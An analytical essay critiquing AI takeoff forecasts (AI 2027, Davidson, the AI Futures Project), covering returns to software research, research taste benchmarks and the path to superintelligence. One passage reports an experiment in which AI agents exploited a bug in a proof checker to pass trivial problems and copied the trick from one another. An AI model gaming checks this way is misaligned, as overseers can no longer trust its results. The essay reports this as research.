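| Mainly the cost of running language models (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The 2026 estimate of r is given to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. It pools four measurements of efficiency growth, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Used individually, these measurements would give values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest measurement counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing power.

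Most of these estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which probably makes them too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware. Forethought starts from estimates like those in the table and allows up to a doubling for faster models and improvements made after the main training run, then up to another doubling for new capabilities. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. The adjustments are judgements, but the lower range is the fairer comparison for the takeoff forecast, and an r of 4 is twice its upper end.

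### Cheaper old abilities or new ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland think these methods miss the most important kind of progress. Davidson mainly measures efficiency, such as how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match a 2015 AI system. They call this measuring "down". Measuring "up" would mean estimating how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match a 2025 AI system.

The two answers could be very different. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the analogy of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who would never match the best engines even if he studied for billions of years. Similarly, an old algorithm might never acquire some new abilities, no matter how much compute it had, in which case the improvement would be infinite when measured upwards. Davidson doubles his r to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little.

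They are probably right that efficiency understates progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which is some evidence for this. A comparison at the performance of a large modern model would therefore show a bigger compute saving than one at the lower performance of an old model. But some of the historical gains may have depended on growing compute.

Measuring upwards is difficult because nobody can afford to train an old algorithm until it matches a frontier model, and it might never match one. New abilities are also hard to quantify. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 to hold helpful conversations. It was clearly more useful, but there is no obvious way to measure by how much. Forethought therefore counts a new ability as doubling software quality if it raises the AI's intellectual output as much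 as doubling its efficiency would. Applying that definition requires estimating how many extra researchers would be worth as much as a given improvement in researchers' ability.

Such an exchange rate may not exist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that standard growth models imply enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could, a small improvement in quality could be worth more than any increase in numbers, and an r based on efficiency would be too low.

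The paper therefore measures capability separately, as the share of research tasks that AI can do. It estimates this share from the length of the tasks that AI completes in METR's tests, and finds returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4, but it describes AI taking over tasks that humans already do, and an SAR has by definition taken over all of them. In this framework, doing a task better than any human counts as greater efficiency, but the efficiency data mostly track the resources needed to reach a fixed standard, so they don't capture the improvement that separates an SIAR from an SAR.

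The paper also finds that strong returns in one area can't compensate for weak returns in the other. AI that can do more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the paper's simulations, and efficiency has the weaker return in 80%.

An r of 4 is also high compared with the most generous estimates of past progress. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, an r of 4 implies that software improves about 31-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland can answer that even Ho's figure leaves out new abilities. But they got 4 from a survey of eight people and a guess that one step would take five years, not from measuring those abilities, so the case for 4 is much weaker than the case that Davidson's 1.2 is too low.

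### How much better software could get

Returns must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what any program can do on a given set of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this in a footnote but hold r constant across the gap because they expect it to change little over such a short time. If r were 4 before the SAR and 2 afterwards, the gap would take 60 human-only years instead of 19.

Modellers disagree about the limit on software efficiency. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, caps it by default at 10,000 times the 2025 level, or about 13 doublings. Davidson's default is a trillion times, or about 40 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low.

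Even the lower limit might leave enough room for an SIAR. If software became 100 times as efficient between 2025 and the SAR, between six and seven doublings of efficiency would remain. The step to an SIAR is a tenfold to 25-fold improvement in research ability, or three to five doublings. That step would fit within the limit if each doubling of efficiency roughly doubled ability, though r would probably be falling by then. Progress can also stall long before it reaches a limit. In Davidson's 2023 report, the median software explosion improves effective compute by only two to three orders of magnitude, although his default limit allows twelve.

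Forethought argues that AI able to automate research is unlikely to be near the limit of improvement. Humans were the first species clever enough to do science, and nothing suggests they are the cleverest possible. Training such AI will also probably have taken orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so training could become much more efficient. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly r would fall as researchers used up that room.

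Training time could delay the step even if r stayed high. According to Chan and colleagues, a frontier training run can take three months or more, which is most of the time the forecast allows between the SAR and the SIAR. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain mostly avoids the problem by continuing to train existing models after the SC instead of starting from scratch. If the SIAR needed a new design, the company would have time for about one full-length training run.

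## Research taste and the 250-fold speedup

The forecast gives the SIAR a progress multiplier of 250, ten times the SAR's 25. The whole increase comes from better research taste, which means how much the company learns from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that without better taste, the shortage of experiment compute would keep the multiplier from rising much further.

### From 3.25 to 250

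According to the survey of company researchers, a company where everyone had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had the median researcher's. The SIAR is two such gaps above the best researcher, which gives a factor of 3.25 × 3.25, or 10.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this to 10 and multiply it by 25 to get the SIAR's multiplier of 250. If they had used the survey's figure for all skills, 6.25, instead of the one for taste, the multiplier would be nearly 1,000.

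The next table shows how the length of takeoff depends on the gap, using the earlier formula and the forecast's human-only times. It also rescales the superintelligence multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland derive from the same jump.

| Best researcher's taste relative to the median | SIAR's multiplier | Length of takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 25 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 56 | 2.1 |
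| 2 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 3.25 | 250 | 0.85 |
| 6.25 | 980 | 0.6 |

Takeoff could still be fast even if the survey is far off. If the best researcher's taste were only 1.5 times the median, superintelligence would still arrive about two years after the superhuman coder. Takeoff speed depends more on whether AI can repeat the gap between the median and best researchers twice, starting from the best researcher's level. If AI's taste stopped improving at that level, takeoff would last five years.

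### How much researchers differ

Besides the survey, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite their conversations with company researchers and the very high pay of the best ones. Pay and reputation are weak evidence of taste. A company may pay a researcher for knowing a competitor's methods or for attracting other recruits. A famous result may owe a lot to colleagues, luck or having more compute than anyone else.

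Luck alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 1,000 researchers with identical taste each try ten projects, and every project has a 20% chance of success. The median researcher will have two successes, while the luckiest will probably have at least seven, or 3.5 times as many. A colleague who judged them by their records would see a gap slightly larger than the survey's. The respondents knew their colleagues' reasoning as well as their records, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

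Direct tests of experts have found little research taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to predict which of two ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best researcher on each topic scored 60% on average, but Wen and colleagues used the same answers to identify the best researchers and to score them. The best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would average about 69%, so the 60% score is not evidence that some of the experts were better than others.

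Experts also disagree about what good research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals. Before any discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% after they talked in pairs, counting only judgments they felt strongly about.

These tests don't refute the 3.25. Wen's experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, reading summaries of other people's ideas, whereas a researcher who has worked on a problem for months knows far more about it. Neither study set out to test the best researchers at a leading company, whose taste the forecast depends on. But if experts can't reliably recognise good ideas, eight of them probably can't measure their colleagues' taste very accurately either.

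### Room above the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. They reason from the range of human ability, guessing that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The average person could hardly do AI research at all. Differences among the best researchers are also large, and they would be smaller if those researchers were close to a limit. The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* makes a similar argument from biology. Human brains differ very little, so if such small differences have large effects on taste, bigger changes in design could have much larger effects.

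Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how far the scale continues by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The ceiling might then be about as far above the greatest researchers as they are above their more ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also imagine 1,000 Earths, or a million, and suppose that the best researcher across all of them would have perhaps ten times the taste of the best on ours, which is roughly the taste of an SIAR. They expect AI to go further still, because AI designs can vary much more than human brains. They call this reasoning "highly speculative".

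The many Earths would probably produce less than a tenfold improvement. Suppose our world has 100,000 AI researchers whose taste follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for OpenBrain's staff. By their guesses, the best researcher has about 10 to 33 times the taste of the global median. The best on 1,000 Earths would then be only two to three times as good as the best on ours, and the best on a million Earths four to seven times as good. A tenfold gain would require a distribution with a heavier tail.

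A more basic flaw in the analogy with Lindy's law is that we have no reason to treat the best human as a random point between ordinary researchers and the ceiling. The law makes sense for a pile of leaves because someone who comes across it has no reason to think it is near the start or the end of its existence. Differences among people can't show how much better another kind of mind could be.

Human researchers are probably not at the limit of research taste. An AI could remember every experiment a company has run, which would help it avoid repeating failures. It is unclear whether the remaining improvement is twofold or a thousandfold, and the answer depends partly on what experiments can reveal.

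Avoiding dead ends helps only until there are none left, so a thousandfold gain would almost certainly require AI to devise experiments much more informative than any a human would have thought of.

Randomness sets another limit. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) repeated 24 AI experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting conditions of the training. From the spread of results, they calculated that even a perfect forecaster's predictions of an experiment's score would have an average error of at least 0.21 on their scale. Assuming that each experiment will score the same as the one before gives an error of 0.61. In late 2026, the best models were about halfway between the two. Noise also makes small improvements harder to confirm, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs, no matter who designed the experiment.

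### When better taste would be enough

The AI Futures Project's newer model replaces the fixed multipliers with a rule for how taste improves, measured in standard deviations above the median human researcher. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations up, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. AIs replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains, so it improves slowly at first, then faster as AIs replace better researchers.

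This scale has to extend far beyond human experience. Having ten times the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile means being 8.5 standard deviations above the median, which is further than we would expect of anyone who has ever lived. In a survey of 12 people, the project found that each standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as in the middle. Nobody can run that survey for taste above the human range, though the model slows improvement as taste approaches an assumed limit.

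On fixed hardware, better taste and better software reinforce each other in the same kind of loop as before. The model's formula for the growth rate of software efficiency, S, is:

growth rate of S ∝ taste × experiment throughput / S^β

Experiment throughput is how much experimental work the lab can do with its coders and machines. As before, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and throughput stays the same, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). This rate rises over time only if m is greater than β. The project calls this a taste-only singularity, because progress would keep accelerating even without faster coding or more compute.

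Suppose β is 1, so the lab needs twice the research effort to keep the same growth rate each time its software doubles in efficiency. If taste also doubles, the growth rate stays the same. If taste improves 2.5-fold, the growth rate rises by a quarter, and if taste improves 1.5-fold, it falls by a quarter.

The ratio m/β plays the same role as r in the previous section. With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case, so m/β is about 0.8. The AI 2027 simulation had an r of 2.8. A taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. The older model is more aggressive mainly because it implies that AI's taste improves faster. Nobody had measured this rate for research taste, so for the newer model the project estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills.

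### Predicting which ideas will work

Several groups have since tested AI's research taste. In the simplest tests, a model chooses between two ideas. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and gave it a tool for searching the literature. The trained model picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. In every pair, at least one idea was too recent to be in the model's original training data. Leading models without this training did no better than chance.

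Of the 45 pairs that the experts judged, the trained model got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22. The model did about as well (63.6%) on 35 unpublished ideas. These samples are too small to show how far ahead of the experts it was.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They trained it on results from public leaderboards, and it picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A company with records of thousands of its own experiments, including unpublished failures, could presumably train a more accurate model.

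High accuracy in these tests saves few experiments. If exactly one of two ideas works, a lab that tries them in random order needs 1.5 experiments on average to find it. With a judge that is right 77% of the time, the lab needs 1.23, so it finds the working idea about 1.2 times as fast. Even a perfect judge would make it only 1.5 times as fast. The gain could be much larger with a long list of ideas, most of them bad.

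Other tests compare AI's judgment with people's opinions, which are a less reliable standard than experimental results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two papers will receive more citations. Citations partly measure popularity, so this test has the same weakness as judging researchers by their reputations. In Baig and colleagues' benchmark of 92 pairs of safety proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and most of the models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree 77% of the time. A low score on this benchmark shows that a model's preferences differ from those of experienced researchers, but not whose preferences would lead to better research.

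### Choosing their own experiments

An AI researcher also has to come up with the ideas it chooses between. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The models found the tasks and methods that researchers went on to work on, but rarely the concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals were furthest behind the human papers on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models probably weren't seeing opportunities that people had missed.

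In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had every proposed experiment run instead of relying on predictions. Six leading models each read seven recent papers, proposed five small experiments per paper, forecast the results and ranked the experiments. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the outcomes. The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Reviewers judged that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

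The models were better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the models had written down first. For one paper, all four larger models, alone and in teams, began with the same experiment. This supports the takeoff model's discount for lost diversity. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) also found that different models share some preferences that the papers' human authors don't.

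Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases, and that of the best model from April 2026 in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could therefore help a researcher who was stuck, but letting them make every decision would probably have made the research worse.

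### Taste as a saving in time

TasteVal comes closest to measuring taste as the takeoff model defines it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model, and gave each researcher, human or AI, 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. The researchers only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coder ran the experiments for all of them, so programming skill made little difference. If an AI model needs 20 hours to reach a score that the best human attempt reached in 40, its taste counts as twice as good.

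Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks, with at least two attempting each one. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03 times the taste of those attempts. Since December 2025, the leading models' taste had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

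If the best attempts were typical of the median researcher at a leading company, Opus 5.5 would be about 70% of the way to the best researcher on a logarithmic scale. An SIAR would need about 34 times the median researcher's taste, or nearly four more doublings.

Part of the acceleration may come from the way TasteVal measures taste. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. When scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, a slightly better result can save many hours of computing, so a steady improvement in results can look like a sudden improvement in taste.

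The models also made their gains without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the final submissions. Most tuned a known method or combined several, some modified a component, and none introduced a new method. The experts didn't introduce one either, as 20% of their submissions tuned a known method, 72% combined existing ones and 8% modified a component. So the test doesn't show that people are better at inventing, and it can't show whether AI could reach a multiplier of 250 by finding experiments that people would never have tried.

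When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for experiment results, its research taste seemed to improve about 1.4-fold, though the uncertainty interval includes no improvement. It began to write down predictions and decide in advance when it would abandon an experiment. This gives some support to Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that a large AI workforce could get more out of scarce compute by thinking harder about each run.

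Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into the AI Futures Project's model. With Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, a taste-only singularity occurs in 51% of simulations. If taste keeps improving with general AI ability as quickly as it has on TasteVal since December 2025, it occurs in 88%. This calculation depends on how fast AI's taste is improving rather than how good it already is, which makes it less sensitive to how easy the tasks are. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an older and a newer model both lost roughly half their measured taste, so the gap between them stayed about the same. But all eight tasks came with a problem already chosen, and the calculation assumes AI is getting better at choosing problems just as quickly.

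## From superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field

The last gap in the takeoff model is between an AI that is far better than anyone at AI research and one that is far better than anyone at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that closing it would take 95 years of research by humans alone, but about two months with AI speeding up the work. They had no survey for this step, so they estimated it by comparison with the previous one, from superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

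Part of the distance arises because ASI has to double the best professional's lead over the median of the whole field, rather than over the median of one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median machine-learning professional is slightly better than the company's worst researcher. If the worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the best professional's lead over the field's median is a little under twice the lead over the company's median, which adds a little under one jump. They add about half a jump for extending the AI's ability from AI research to every other field. The total is 1.25 jumps, which they raise to 1.5.

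The returns formula then converts jumps into years of research. In the median case, humanity has accumulated 15 years of research by the SAR and 33.75 by the SIAR, so one jump multiplies the total by 2.25. One and a half jumps multiply it by about 3.4, to 114 years, of which 80 are new research. If the number of jumps were not rounded up from 1.25, the new research would come to 59 years. The simulation's median is 95 years because it draws the inputs from wide ranges, and the median result need not equal the result for the median inputs.

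The 80% interval, from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years, is so wide because the number of jumps is an exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow between 0.3 and 7.5 jumps. With the other inputs at their medians, 7.5 jumps take about 15,000 years. If the earlier step from the median researcher to the SAR also takes 10 years instead of 5, the same 7.5 jumps take 2.6 million years.

The allowance for the wider field looks low by Kokotajlo and Lifland's other estimates. If the allowance is three quarters of a jump, the company's median researcher is only about 2.4 times as good as the field's. Elsewhere they guess that the difference in research taste is at least threefold and possibly tenfold. A tenfold difference would raise the allowance to two jumps, and closing the whole gap would then take nearly six months at the forecast's multipliers.

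### The 2,000-fold multiplier

The jump from SAR to SIAR raised the progress multiplier tenfold, to 250, so 1.25 more jumps should multiply it by 10^1.25, or about 18, to roughly 4,400. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 8 instead of 18 because they expect the returns to research effort to fall, which gives a multiplier of 2,000. When they raise the number of jumps from 1.25 to 1.5, they write that they expect returns to be "increasing", but this must be a slip, since increasing returns would shorten the gap.

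Falling returns are a good reason to lengthen the gap but not to lower the multiplier at the end of it, because they make an AI of a given ability take longer to build without changing how much it speeds up research. A better reason for a lower multiplier is that the half jump into other fields might do little for AI research. Leaving it out gives a multiplier of about 1,400, but this hardly affects the forecast. With 95 human-only years, the gap takes about nine weeks if the multiplier ends at 1,400 and six and a half if it ends at 4,400.

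### Why other skills might come cheaply

The half-jump assumption matters most here because everything before it concerned a single occupation. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI research takes a broad set of abilities, many of which would carry over to other work, especially if the company trains its AI in environments designed to teach general skills. They also expect AI to have been improving in other fields all along, though its abilities there would lag its research ability by varying amounts. The SIAR would therefore already have some ability in those fields.

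Second Thoughts quotes the scenario's description of Agent-5, the AI that OpenBrain has in November 2027. Agent-5 specializes in AI research, but it is also better at the company's internal politics than any group of humans. It gained this skill by combining general intelligence and fast learning with the company's emails and Slack messages.

An SIAR could also reach other fields without being good at them. Its job is to make AI learn better, so it might design a system that learns contract law from a few hundred cases. This is probably the best argument for a small jump, because it relies on the one skill the SIAR has by definition.

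But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate its own research before most other jobs because companies have a strong incentive to automate it, data is easy to get, and the work is almost entirely cognitive. These reasons count against their case for the step from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field. Fields where data is scarce and much of the work is physical or social would be harder to learn, even for an AI that had mastered AI research.

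The next table shows how the length of the gap depends on this guess. It keeps the rest of the distance at one jump, uses the median inputs, and raises the multiplier from 250 to 2,000 as in the forecast.

| Jumps needed to extend to other fields | Human-only time (years) | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 4 weeks |
| 0.5 (the forecast) | 80 | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 137 | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 351 | 7 months |
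| 4 | 1,912 | 3 years |
| 6.5 | 14,745 | 25 years |

Mastering other fields could take four times as much work as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, and the AI would still do it within the year. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to errors in that estimate, but much less robust to errors in the assumption that all of this work can go at least 250 times as fast as humans would do it.

### Feedback from outside the lab

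Suppose 1% of the 95 human-only years is spent waiting for events such as a clinical trial, a harvest or a customer's decision. AI cannot speed up that part, so it still takes nearly a year, and the gap lasts 13 months instead of two. If the share is 5%, the gap lasts about five years.

In Second Thoughts, Newman argues that AI 2027 treats research as something that happens entirely inside an AI company, leaving little time to learn from experience or from experts. The AI would have to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy without having run many businesses. His counterexample is Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which has spent about 20 years testing cars, fixing the software and testing again. When Waymo rented a car park next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of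 the night, a problem nobody had thought to test for. A commenter under the essay adds that AI 2027 explains how experiments would speed up AI research but overlooks the experiments needed to learn every other skill.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more serious example from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

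In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the general problem the embodied bottleneck. An AI can think up a new biological mechanism at digital speed, but confirming it takes as long as the chemical reactions do. They connect this with a more speculative worry that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, AI might improve only as fast as experimental science does.

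These delays can overlap, which weakens the objection. A company could run trials in hundreds of fields at once, and a very capable AI would learn more from each trial. Genewein and colleagues also expect simulations to replace some real experience, though not for new organisms or for complex weather over long periods. But the original definition of ASI covers every cognitive task, so the date of ASI depends on the field that takes longest.

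An AI could learn to match good professionals from existing records, such as centuries of court judgments, medical notes and company accounts. These records help less with surpassing experts, because they contain no examples of work twice as far above the best professional as the best is above the median. To reach that level, the AI needs some other way to tell better answers from worse ones. In chess it can use the rules of the game, which determine who wins, but diplomacy has no such rules.

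Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical obstacles to AI that improves itself. Scores can mislead even in mathematics. In one experiment they describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, which Genewein and colleagues take as a hopeful sign that AI could help police such tests.

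A few tasks may also leave no room for an AI to be much better than the best human. Newman mentions forecasting and persuasion as possible examples in a footnote. If the best forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, no AI will double their lead, so ASI will never arrive under a literal reading of the definition.

### Uneven ability in 2026

By late 2026, AI was far ahead of most people in some fields but still depended on them in others. Genewein and colleagues list some of its results. AI proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. It also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of quantum computers, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It translated a 500,000-line program into another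 programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, argues that AI agents make AI companies more productive but cannot yet do the research without humans. It proposes a demanding test for whether AI has replaced the people who build it. The leading company would have to be able to fire its entire technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%.

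AI proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians without becoming an independent AI researcher, which is evidence against easy transfer of ability between fields. This also reverses the order in the model, where AI masters AI research before other fields. The reversal partly helps the forecast, because if AI is already superhuman in mathematics and much of programming when the superintelligent AI researcher arrives, the last step has less left to cover.

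The remaining work may be the hard part, though, because nearly everything on Genewein and colleagues' list has an answer that a computer can check, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a security flaw lets an attacker in. The main exception is a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs, which produces hypotheses that people have to test.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR reported the same month that AI was also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Both can be right, because the gap widens whenever AI improves faster on checkable tasks. The important question for the takeoff model is how many months or years open-ended skills lag behind. If that lag grows as AI improves, the half jump would be too small, even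 if every skill kept improving.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the slow pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. This forecast concerns what AI could do, not how soon people would let it, so slow adoption affects the forecast only where an AI has to be in use to learn, as Waymo's cars did.

### Top-Expert-Dominating AI

The AI Futures Project's later model adds a milestone between the SIAR and ASI called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which equals or surpasses the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. An AI meets this standard if, brought back to the present and given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power, but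 it need not do all of them at once.

TED-AI only has to equal the best experts, whereas ASI has to double their lead. The original model went from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything in one step, and combined breadth and quality into a single number of jumps. With the new milestone, an AI can be an SIAR and still be worse than a good lawyer at law. The three months of preparation also allow for the time and money an AI may need to acquire skill in a new field, and the 95% threshold means that a few difficult occupations no longer delay the date.

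The project's revised definition of ASI keeps the 95% and the three months, but redefines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained for the job. This keeps the standard from depending on how selective each profession is. In a very selective profession, such as theoretical physics, the change probably lowers the median and so makes the standard for ASI harder to meet.

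According to Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives, for someone who expects it within a few years. Lifland told AXRP that he expects superintelligence to arrive noticeably later than TED-AI, especially without a rapid software explosion.

The new milestone does not resolve how AI research ability transfers to other fields. The newer model still sets the distance from the SAR to TED-AI as a number of jumps, and the AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

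### What a 2,000-fold speedup would mean

Taken literally, a multiplier of 2,000 means that AI would achieve in a year what would take human researchers 2,000 years. In Second Thoughts, Newman suggests how AI might reach a speedup of 2,500, the figure in the scenario. It could be ten times better at choosing experiments, learn five times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute. Each of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the model requires all four together or something equally good.

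The 2,000-fold multiplier is relative to humans working on the much harder problems that remain by then, so progress would not look 2,000 times as fast as today's. In an extreme example Lifland gave on AXRP, an AI with a million-fold multiplier would make very little progress if algorithms were already almost perfect, though it would transform research if brought back to the present.

In the model, ten years of research have accumulated when AI first matches the median researcher, so another year of human work adds 10%. By ASI the total is 114 years, and a year of human work adds less than 1%, so the same people would increase the total about 11 times more slowly in percentage terms. If a given percentage of extra research still produced the same improvement, a 2,000-fold multiplier would make AI improve about 175 times as fast as human researchers could improve it at the earlier date. If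 returns had fallen by then, the figure would be lower.

The scenario's multiplier keeps rising, reaching a million by 2035, but Kokotajlo and Lifland question whether the number is still meaningful at that point. Chimpanzees would never have discovered what human civilisation has, even with unlimited time. AI may likewise make discoveries that humans never would, for which the multiplier would be infinite. They suggest reading a million as a loose average over fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast, fields where it is much faster than that, and fields where humans would never make the same discoveries. They say they aren't sure how to handle this.

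The difficulty affects the human-only time as well. If humans would never make a discovery, they would need an infinite number of years, and dividing infinity by infinity doesn't give a calendar time. The 95-year figure for this gap therefore assumes that people could eventually build ASI unaided. That may be true, since humans can build machines, such as chess engines, that do things they could never do themselves, but nobody can check it by asking researchers how long it would take them.

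A forecast of this stage could estimate how long each doubling of AI's research ability takes relative to the one before, without comparing AI with humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs imply a ratio of about 0.7. Because this ratio depends only on AI and its machines, it would still be meaningful after the multiplier stopped being so.

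## Other takeoff models and the one that replaced it

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a progress multiplier for each milestone by hand. Other modellers use equations to calculate the speedup from how much of the work AI can do, and the AI Futures Project switched to this approach in December 2025. The models start at different points and measure different things, so a three-year takeoff in one can describe much the same future as a one-year takeoff in another.

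### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

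Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed depends on three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computations per dollar × dollars spent

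All three grow as people invest more, and AI speeds up all three. It does some of the research on software and chips, and its work in other industries enlarges the economy that pays for the training runs. The next table shows how the estimate changes as Davidson adds these effects.

| What the estimate includes | Time from 20% to 100% (years) |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation with human investment only | 8 |
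| Full model with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 2.9 |

The last figure is lower partly because runs where full automation needs little compute can't have very long distances. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case its automation is already well under way at the 20% mark. The 80% interval is 0.8 to 12.5 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the simulation, gives a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, so the median should be read as approximate.

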